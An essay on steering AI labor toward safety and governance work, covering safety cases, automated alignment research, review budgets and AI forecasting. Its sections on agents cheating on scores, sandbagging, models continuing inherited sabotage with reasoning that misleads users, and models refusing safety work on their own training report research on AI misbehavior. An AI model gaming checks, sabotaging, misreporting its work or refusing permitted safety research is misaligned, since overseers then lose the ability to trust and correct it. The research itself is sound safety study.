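Amodei can also point to an earlier, longer delay, when Anthropic held back the release of its finished Mythos model from February to June 2026. He wrote that the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Holding back a release costs revenue, but it need not slow capability research, because the company can keep using the model internally and may even have more compute to run it for research. Restrictions on internal use therefore matter more for the direction of AI labor than release dates do.

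Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in a September 2026 interview that the company had shifted 5–10% of compute toward safety. Moving compute affects AI labor more directly than moving staff, but the size of this shift depends on whether the figure refers to all compute or only R&D compute. R&D took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. If that share held in 2026, 5–10% of all compute would be 10–20% of R&D compute, well above the 6% that Anthropic measured for safety. If the figure refers to R&D compute, the shift would be 2.5–5% of all compute.

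The share a company gives safety after a 5–10% shift also depends on where it started. One that already gave 5% would reach 10–15%, while one that started near zero would only have caught up with Anthropic. It also matters how the company uses the chips. Astra's hacking ability gave OpenAI urgent reasons to use compute for monitoring and containment, and that use could rise quickly without adding much alignment research.

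Transfers are also easy to reverse. A company can send 100 people back to their old teams without announcing it, and each of them may have good reasons to go. Colleagues would notice, and outsiders might eventually see the change in job titles or in the names on technical papers. It would be harder for outsiders to see if the company moved compute back. Anthropic could publish how many of the transferred employees are still doing safety work after six months and how much compute their projects used. This would take little effort and reveal few technical secrets.

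### Making safety a condition of the next training run

All of these measures ask a company to give something up. A different kind of rule would require the company to complete a safety case, showing that a large training run is safe enough, before starting the run. Executives who want to start the run would then have a commercial reason to put AI labor on producing the evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is about this kind of requirement.

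Suppose a company has 1,000 agents. Preparing its next run takes 30,000 agent-days of capability work and, under its own rules, 10,000 agent-days of safety work. If it keeps 60 agents on safety throughout, the safety case will take 167 days. If it assigns 250 to safety and the rest to capabilities, both jobs will take 40 days. Moving agents to safety work lets the company start the run about four months sooner, so it has a reason to do so even if it doesn't care about the public.

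The time people need to review the evidence strengthens this incentive and gives the company a reason to do safety research early. If reviewers need 30 days, a company that does the capability work first finishes it on day 30, finishes the safety work on day 40, and waits until day 70 for approval. If it puts all 1,000 agents on safety first, it can submit the evidence on day 10, do the capability work during the review, and start training on day 40. In practice, only part of the safety work can come first, because some evidence depends on design choices that the capability teams have yet to make.

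A weakness of this arrangement is that the company decides how much evidence is enough. If it cuts the requirement from 10,000 agent-days to 2,000, training can start on day 32 instead of day 40, and safety's share of the agents' work falls from 25% to about 6%. Executives who are falling behind a rival will be tempted to make that cut. A company should set the requirement before it knows the results, and give the final decision to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the training run.

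Agents may also produce a persuasive case instead of a sound one. They could run hundreds of tests and select the reassuring results, or write more pages than any reviewer can read. Thezvi raises a similar concern about the risk reports companies already write, and doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. A company could partly address the problem by assigning some agents to attack the case, giving them credit for finding errors, and having a person decide which objections stand. It could also limit the length of the case and require a test whose failure would stop the run. Neither approach would do much if the company's leaders wanted the case to pass regardless.

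Anthropic's recent history shows how fragile the condition can be. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of internal rules, links the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. In February 2026, version 3 removed a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when pausing would hurt it most. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review of the change, describes the new approach as replacing hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. The reviewer still credits Anthropic with honesty, arguing that it is better to drop a commitment openly than to keep it on paper and break it later.

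The effect on incentives can be large even if the company never waives a requirement. In the example with a 30-day review, a company that does the safety work first starts training on day 40. A company that skips it and hopes for a waiver starts on day 30 if it gets one and on day 70 if it doesn't. On average, skipping the work leads to an earlier start only if the chance of a waiver is above 75%. A requirement can therefore work even if enforcement isn't certain. But team leads have to believe that executives will probably enforce it, and removing a pledge to pause weakens that belief.

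Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports another criticism by Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation. Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" to accompany its scaling policy, and Calvin says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. That is a serious gap for directing AI labor, because models do capability research inside the company, often before any customer has used them. Amodei replied to Calvin's criticisms with a list of Anthropic's costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and supporting California's AI safety law. Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's list can both be accurate, because a company may often act with restraint and still avoid binding itself to do so.

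Nine months after Anthropic removed the pause pledge, it postponed pre-training anyway. According to Mathur, Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards its models must meet before training begins. The Standard reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. This is close to the arrangement in the example, since the next run depends on progress in safety. It is also good evidence that a company can slow down without having promised to. But Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory, and its staff can't be sure it will keep the standard if a competitor releases a strong model.

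OpenAI made a broader statement on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that they gave no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Such a statement can affect public debate, but researchers planning their work can't learn from it which experiments must succeed before OpenAI trains its next model.

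A condition works better when someone outside the company can tell whether it applies. Anthropic's scaling policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. METR published its investigation of Anthropic in November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR then compared the report with the policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She could do this because the threshold was public and METR had been allowed to examine the company's data, though her conclusion was tentative and not a formal finding.

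Anthropic could open its January decision to the same kind of check by publishing beforehand which security and alignment results would allow pre-training to start and which would extend the delay. Embedded evaluators could then report whether the company had obtained those results, without disclosing the technical details. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Anthropic could still change its mind after publishing the criteria, but it would have to do so in public.

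## Turning alignment problems into work AI systems can do and people can check

Reserving compute for safety helps only if a company has safety work for its agents to do. Asking a thousand agents to solve alignment would achieve little, because neither they nor their supervisors could tell whether they were making progress. People first have to turn the problem into tasks whose results they can check. Checking takes skilled labor, so a company can run short of reviewers long before compute becomes the limit.

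### Automating a pipeline and automating research

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes two uses of AI labor. In pipeline automation, AI systems carry out a procedure that people designed. In research automation, they also make some of the decisions about what to investigate and how.

Automated pipelines are well suited to building tests for dangerous behavior. People decide which behavior to look for, and agents build simulated workplaces where it might appear, run the model in them, and discard the simulations that don't work. Similarly, in interpretability, once researchers have found patterns of activity inside a model, a language model can label thousands of them by reading the text that triggers each one. Pipelines can also repair models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent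 that retrains models to reduce known safety failures, such as political bias, with little human involvement.

A company with a good pipeline can use each new model in it and get better safety work almost immediately. The Apollo post recommends building pipelines before a new model is ready. For monitoring, that means preparing tests for whether people can trust the new model as a monitor, and the procedures it will run if it passes.

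The Anthropic project in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap is an example of research automation. The agents proposed their own ideas for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, tested them, and built on the results, though people chose the question and the scoring metric. The Apollo post expressed doubt that the AI systems of its time could automate much research, but it still recommends that researchers prepare by writing up many well-specified projects. Once agents make experiments easy to run, a stock of good project descriptions may be worth more than another finished project.

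### From a failure to a research task

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could retrain models to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic also released this August 2026 study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The first title is more accurate because the procedure works only for failures that people already know how to measure. Other safety teams could adapt the procedure.

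1. Pick a failure and describe the behavior precisely. Chen and colleagues defined deception as stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure.
2. Find or build a model that shows the failure. Researchers sometimes train a flawed model on purpose. Chen and colleagues instead chose existing open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which agents could retrain in minutes. They skipped any model that scored above 90% on one of the tests, since it had little room to improve, or below 5%, since it might lack the basic skill the test required.
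3. Define a score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. When agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests.
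4. Hold back a test. It should measure the same failure in a new setting, and agents should have no access to it. Chen and colleagues stored theirs under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read.
5. Set a budget and rules. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip, and each run lasted up to 48 hours. Agents could not train on benchmark data or copy good behavior from a stronger model. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, math or following instructions.
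6. Run many agents. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel and shared their results on a forum. Each wrote a short paper on its method before training, so it couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the result. A monitor compared the paper with the code.
7. Review the best results. From the leading methods, Chen and colleagues picked the one with the highest held-out score. They then tested it on a larger model and with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and judges the response.

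The last step needs a fresh test because the held-out score is no longer independent evidence once researchers have used it to choose a winner. Chen and colleagues therefore used the Petri audit as the final check.

### What the agents achieved

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behavior in almost all Petri audits.

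For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents overtook that proposal after 6.4 hours on average.

Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against 20% for the researchers, but this comparison favors the agents. The human figure is an average over six researchers, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. The researchers also couldn't see how a proposal scored and revise it. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. The central idea of both was to train the model to give the honest answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie.

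But the agents were much cheaper. Each used about $4 of inference an hour, while each researcher earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, and one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. A full 48-hour run costs up to $960. These totals exclude the cost of the chips used for training and the people who prepared the tests.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents human proposals as starting points in 30 runs. These agents did about as well as the agents that chose their own direction in another 30 runs. Both groups had read the same literature, and most agents stayed close to it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. The agents were good at refining known ideas through many trials, which is useful when a known idea is nearly good enough.

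Scores on following instructions fell for all ten methods reported in the paper, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The methods still passed the capability check because its samples were too small to reliably reject drops below about 11 to 13 points. A company would need a stricter check before using any of these methods in a product.

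Another trial came closer to the job companies hope AI will do, helping to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 optimized its results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

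All of these scores are stand-ins for behavior in real use. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also can't work on a failure that nobody knows how to measure. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Agents can use these tests to work on the failure, but the tests were added only after it had appeared. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new failures from those of earlier models, which might let researchers write some tests in advance.

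### Questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. An agent had six days, $3,000 of inference and additional credits for chips to write its own paper on each question. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper.

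The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but tested them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. They presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They left more than half of their inference budgets unused, although their papers didn't meet the agents' own standards. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats.

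The agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the model. Chen and colleagues had already decided what counted as progress, while Kirgis and colleagues left that judgment to the agents. Improving a small model's scores is also an easier standard to meet than writing a paper for a top conference.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, reproduced nearly all the same problems. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. For now, a safety team can let agents do the engineering in an open-ended project, but a person should decide what evidence would settle the question and when to abandon an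 approach.

### Why good-looking results may be wrong

Carlsmith distinguishes work that people judge by experiment from work they judge by argument, which helps explain which results a company can trust. A company can run an experiment to see whether a monitor catches planted sabotage, but it has to rely mostly on argument to judge whether a safety case has considered every important way a model could cause harm. People can also judge a theory by experiment if it makes predictions, and Carlsmith gives Einstein's relativity as an example.

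Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first and use it to find better ways to check arguments. AI agents could run many experiments on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. One such method splits a hard question into smaller ones. Nobody knows how much work these methods will let people judge. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the work and had AI systems debate it for them.

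Experiments still need checking because agents can game a score. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise its score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden method. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard.

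Cheating can be more common in other settings. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models in hacking exercises. The monitor in the Anthropic study also relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models might not do.

An honest agent can also make mistakes that reviewers miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues that training agents on human approval makes this worse. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers penalize the errors they notice, so training removes 45 of the obvious ones but none of the subtle ones. The total falls from 60 to 15, while the subtle share rises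 from 17% to 67%. Because the work looks much cleaner, reviewers may check it less carefully, even though all 10 subtle errors remain.

Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague would rarely make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.

Another problem is that many results can share the same flaw. Suppose a company runs five tests for hidden bad aims in a model, and each test has a 20% chance of missing them. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss is about 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail, such as the model recognizing that it is being tested, the chance that all five miss is about 10%, even if each test's overall chance of missing them is still 20%. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to share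 assumptions and blind spots, so a thousand reassuring experiments they run may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect than a wrong answer. A model could hold safety research back by submitting correct but mediocre work, and a reviewer looking for errors would find none. Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with the risk that models will secretly work against their developers: the risk may not materialize, researchers may learn to detect and prevent such behavior, or companies may get useful work from these models anyway by checking it very thoroughly. He finds the last option scary and would use it only briefly, to produce research that makes it unnecessary.

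### A review budget

A team can estimate how many agents its reviewers can keep up with by dividing the hours the reviewers have by the hours of checking each agent creates. The table below assumes ten reviewers who each spend 25 hours a week checking results, for a total of 250 hours. The first two columns use a run like Chen and colleagues', in which five agents work for two days and produce 150 methods. The last column uses Kirgis and colleagues' six-day projects. They report that expert grading takes days, and the table assumes three eight-hour days. The other checking times are also assumptions.

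| | Check every method | Check the best and a sample | Check open-ended papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking needed | 1 hour for each of 150 methods | 6 hours for each of the top 5, 1 hour for each of 7 others, and 30 minutes for each of 4 suspected cheats | 24 hours per paper |
| Reviewer hours | 150 per run | 39 per run | 24 per paper |
| Amount checked each week | 1.7 runs | 6.4 runs | 10.4 papers |
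| Agents kept busy full time | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.9 |

Even with selective checking, ten reviewers can keep up with only about nine agents. At $150 an hour, the reviewers' time costs $5,850 per run, about six times the maximum inference cost of $960. With 1,000 agents, the same team could spend 15 minutes a week on each agent's output, or about 100 methods at the pace of this example. More chips for agents would produce more results than the team could check.

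The last column is optimistic because it assumes any reviewer can judge any paper. Kirgis and colleagues needed people who already knew the exact question. Ordinary peer review is a poor substitute for that expertise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

AI reviewers can take over some of the checking. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the AI reviewers never accepted the agents' papers over dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the same problems as the human graders. This suggests they could filter out bad work before it reaches a person. The experiments are weaker evidence that they could approve good work, since neither paper was good enough to test that. If the reviewers run on the same model as the agents, they may miss the same errors.

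Teams can also choose work that needs less human checking per chip-hour. One question in the Apollo post is which safety methods could turn $1 billion of compute into a predictable increase in safety. One candidate is a contest in which a model tries to get a harmless stand-in for a forbidden action past a monitor. A program can check whether the action took place, for example by looking for certain text in a file, and teams can train the monitor against thousands of attempts. People then need to check only the contest's design and a sample of the results.

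Longer experiments also reduce the load on reviewers. An agent that starts one two-day experiment produces far fewer results than one that trains a small model every half hour, but it uses at least as much compute and learns more slowly. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only during agentic work that lasts for days, and they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability.

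### Whether models will do the work

Models sometimes refuse to help with safety research, and a hostile model might pretend to help while damaging it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for both behaviors in simulations of a research assistant's job inside an AI company. The models had to monitor or change the behavior of an AI system, for instance by generating training data or summarizing experiments. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research threatened to change or replace the model itself.

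Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused tasks, and whether they refused generally depended on the purpose of the research. They often refused to help with work that would reduce models' autonomy or that contributed directly to their own training or deployment, even though safety researchers need this kind of help.

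Some of the refusals came from how the test presented a task. The AI system running the simulation sometimes turned ordinary research on math skills into a project to make models solve students' homework, and the tested models declined. A company can at least see that refused work hasn't been done, so it can explain the task's purpose or give the task to another model.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round of testing, with 297 scenarios and newer Claude models. Refusals by Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had fallen almost to zero, and none of the four models tested began sabotage on its own. If each scenario had one independent trial, zero cases in 297 would rule out only sabotage rates above about 1%. A lower rate could still mean a lot of sabotage at a company running thousands of agents. When asked, all the models could reliably tell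 the scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use.

UK AISI also tested what models do when they take over a task in which sabotage has already begun. This could happen in a company where one agent continues another's work.

| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
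| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, in 65% of cases its reasoning didn't match what it told the user, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The situation was artificial, and UK AISI doesn't know what caused the difference or whether models that continue sabotage are more likely to start it. A cautious company could still have a different model inspect inherited work before an agent continues it, and keep the agent's reasoning so reviewers can compare it with the agent's reports.

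### Whether to rely on AI labor at all

Some people think safety research should not depend on AI labor. A company seems to need to know whether AI systems are trustworthy before it can use them to find out. Carlsmith describes a view that any AI able to do science at the level of top researchers would secretly scheme against people by default. If so, the first AI system capable of doing the research would be too dangerous to use. Alignment research also requires AI systems to think about computer security and human psychology, which a hostile system could exploit. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent, even though people already miss errors in what models produce.

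Part of the reply is that people can check some work without trusting whoever did it, for example by rerunning an experiment or testing a retrained model on questions the agent never saw. Carlsmith also thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and he expected that models built in similar ways might not scheme either. Incidents in 2026, such as the one in which agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, make it riskier to assume good behavior, though they don't prove him wrong.

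The alternatives to AI labor are also uncertain. Besides an easy alignment problem and a long pause, Carlsmith considers two others. Powerful AI may take a long time to arrive, but companies can't choose that. Or AI may help scientists emulate human brains on computers. The emulated brains could then do the research quickly, but creating them would be very hard. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these four alternatives.

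The objection is much stronger against letting AI systems decide whether their successors are safe. That decision depends on weighing many imperfect tests, and a mistake could put a dangerous model into use before anyone noticed. People can keep making that decision themselves, choose which failures to study, and write the held-out tests. AI systems would then run the experiments and make the repairs that people can check, leaving researchers more time for the conceptual questions that agents can't yet answer reliably.

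## Putting AI systems to work on governance questions

A safety team can retrain a small model 150 times and keep the version that scores best, but a government can't test 150 wordings of a law this way. Governance research therefore relies more on forecasts, comparisons with other industries, and argument, all of which take longer to check than a quick experiment. Some parts of governance research can be scored, though, and AI systems have become very good at one of them, forecasting events a few months away.

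### Kinds of governance work

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes three groups of AI tools that could help people deal with catastrophic risks. Some help people foresee problems, some help rivals reach agreements and keep them, and others address a specific danger, such as the theft of AI models. Most governance work falls in the first two groups.

| Kind of work | A concrete task | What has a score | What people have to judge |
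|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and risk assessment | Estimate the chance that any model will pass a given hacking test by next June | The forecast, once June arrives | Whether passing the test means real danger |
| Drafting and stress-testing rules | Write a duty to report incidents, then play a company trying to avoid it | How many past incidents the wording covers | Whether the rule is worth its burden |
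| Designing verification | Write software that finds forbidden training runs in a data center's records | Planted runs caught, and false alarms | Whether a rival government would accept the inspection |
| Analyzing institutions | Compare how aviation and nuclear regulators avoided favoring the companies they oversee | The accuracy of dates and quotations | Whether the lesson applies to AI |

Researchers can test a verification method before anyone relies on it. One group of AI agents could hide forbidden training runs in the records of a simulated data center while another group looks for them. Suppose the inspecting software catches 90% of the forbidden runs and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted jobs. If 10 jobs in 10,000 are forbidden, it catches nine and raises about 100 false alarms, so over 90% of its flags are wrong. Rival governments could use this software to choose jobs for closer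 inspection, but an agreement that treated every flag as a violation would soon collapse.

Carlsmith suggests that AI labor could also help design on-chip monitoring mechanisms and privacy-preserving inspections. Forethought adds that AI systems might serve as arms inspectors. A government may refuse human inspectors because they will remember what they saw, whereas a program could report only whether the site complied. Both sides would first have to agree that the program does nothing else.

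Performance at negotiation can also be partly scored. In a simulated negotiation, researchers know what each party wants and can calculate the best deal available, so they can measure how much of the possible gain an AI negotiator achieves. This is harder with real governments, which may hide or misjudge what they want. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group take power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

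In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, discussed which challenges on Forethought's list of "grand challenges" AI labor could help with. The list includes power grabs, values that become fixed too early, and conflict over resources in space. She groups many of these as problems of coordination, compromise, negotiation and finding the truth. For example, nobody wants the destruction that an all-out race for space would bring, and AI systems could search the many possible ways of dividing the resources. But she expects AI systems to be worse at tasks further from machine learning and software engineering, and says they may not design policy well.

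### Why it is easier to neglect than alignment research

Some alignment research has commercial value, but AI products don't depend on better treaties. A few businesses pay for work related to governance, though. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting startup, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. The customer is paying to anticipate rules rather than to improve them.

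The lack of a score also affects what models learn. Cotra points out that developers can train a model on people's thumbs-up ratings of policy papers. This teaches the model to write papers people like. Learning whether a policy works can take years, and by then many other things will have changed.

Even a correct answer to a governance question may have no effect. A company can adopt a new training method as soon as its researchers have tested it, but a draft law matters only if legislators pass it and an agency enforces it. A manager who assigns a thousand agents to work on training methods can show results within weeks, while the results of assigning them to governance depend on people outside the company.

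The company that owns the models would also be restrained by the rules. Its executives may be happy to fund research on rules that would mostly burden a rival. They have less reason to ask how large a fine it would take to change their own behavior, or how an inspector could catch them using a new model too early.

Much of this work needs no large experiments, so outsiders can do it with models that anyone can buy, if someone pays for the usage. Their effort may make more of a difference here than elsewhere. Forethought estimates that extra effort might bring forward an obviously profitable AI tool by only weeks or a few months, but a neglected one by many months or even years.

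Forethought's suggestions include collecting examples of good work and known errors, and building tests that developers can train against. For rule-drafting, researchers could collect regulations in which companies later found loopholes, and see whether a model finds the same loopholes from the original text. The loopholes would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might just remember them. Cotra adds that once AI systems are very good at AI research, people could direct some of that research toward making models better at neglected subjects.

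### How good AI forecasters have become

Forecasting has the clearest test results. The forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 AI systems answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus then compared the combined forecasts of the best AI systems with those of the professionals, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better.

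The AI team scored −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. The humans still won narrowly, but the difference could be due to chance. Individually, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every AI system. Combining systems seemed to help: the top system alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2.

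In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Tournament ranks can be misleading, however. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simpler AI system that placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring cup, or about the top 3%, but was also 33rd among the 54 who took part most.

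Researchers dispute the strongest claim, made in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but comparing AI systems with an old human score is still weaker evidence than a direct contest.

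*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 11, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Copying the price would have been a very good strategy on those questions, but governance questions often have no market price to copy.

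The results suggest that the best AI forecasters are close to strong human ones on short-term questions with clear outcomes. They are also much cheaper and faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A regulator could now afford to ask whether hundreds of events will happen by specific dates, and repeat the questions every month to see which risks are rising.

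### The forecasts that policy needs

Officials usually want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Answering that requires a conditional forecast. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expect gradual improvement, and the institute is preparing a new test.

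Even an accurate conditional forecast can suggest the wrong policy. In an invented example, AI agents are misbehaving widely in half of all possible futures. In those futures, Congress passes a reporting law with 80% probability, and a serious incident occurs with 60% probability whether or not the law passes. In the other half, the figures are 20% and 10%, and the law again has no effect on incidents. Yet the overall chance of a serious incident is 50% if the law passes and 20% if it doesn't, because Congress is more likely to act when agents are already misbehaving widely.

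To find the law's effect, a forecaster has to hold the other conditions fixed. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, but Astral Codex Ten reports no studies of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. This lets them measure exactly how well forecasters predict the effects of a decision, but only within the game.

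AI governance has a further difficulty because even good forecasters predict AI progress badly. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year. Some experts think this is a single run of related misses that may not continue. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

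Governments have begun to buy such forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but gives no results. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using forecasts in decisions may be a harder problem than making them accurate. For example, a minister who learns that the chance of an incident has risen from 10% to 15% still needs to know what further action the increase calls for.

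### Whether AI advice serves its maker

An official who asks a company's model how to regulate that company has reason to distrust the answer. The company chose the training data and decided which answers to reward, so it might have unintentionally biased the model's answers about regulation. Such a bias would be hard to detect in a memo where every sentence is true. If the memo lists three options and all of them are voluntary, checking every fact will not reveal that mandatory options were left out.

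Cotra argues that a misaligned AI would have a motive to undermine not only alignment research but also work that makes people better informed, because better-informed people are more likely to notice the misalignment. Ordinary errors are also a risk, since agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial presented weak negative results as real findings. Such errors could be harder to catch in a policy memo, which has no experiment that a reader could rerun.

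Officials can test for some of this bias. They can describe an incident twice, changing only the name of the company involved, and see whether the model's recommendation changes. They can also test for bias in favor of the AI industry as a whole by replacing "AI developer" with "drug manufacturer" in a draft rule and seeing whether the model supports the rule on less evidence of harm. A difference here would not prove bias, because the industries differ, but the model should be able to explain it.

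Using models from several companies should reveal a model that favors its own maker, but the companies may all prefer light regulation, so agreement between their models is weak evidence about how strict regulation should be. Officials can reduce this problem by writing the list of options themselves, including at least one that the companies oppose, and asking the models for the best case for each.

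Human advice has the same conflict of interest. Fist and colleagues note that much of the best information about automated AI R&D stays inside the companies, and that no disclosure requirement covers most of it. Officials therefore already depend on experts whom the companies employ or choose to inform. AI labor lets a small agency compare many more documents and question a company's claims in more detail. But it can't supply evidence that a company has kept private, and a model that works only from public documents will miss whatever the companies left out of them.

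### When the obstacle is political will

AI agents could write many memos on governance, but these won't help if nobody reads them, or if officials already know what to do and don't want to do it. Carlsmith lists political will among the practical concerns about using AI labor for safety, although he thinks AI systems might help significantly with coordination. Astral Codex Ten says it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously.

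Sometimes, though, governments are unwilling to act because they don't trust each other, and better verification could change that. Suppose a country gains 1 unit if it and its rival both slow down, loses 4 if it slows down and the rival cheats, and gets 0 if it keeps racing. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the country is more than 80% confident that its rival will comply. At 60% confidence, slowing down is worth −1 on average. If inspections raise confidence to 90%, it is worth +0.5. Inspections can therefore change the leaders' best choice without changing their values, but they won't change the mind of a government that wants above all to win.

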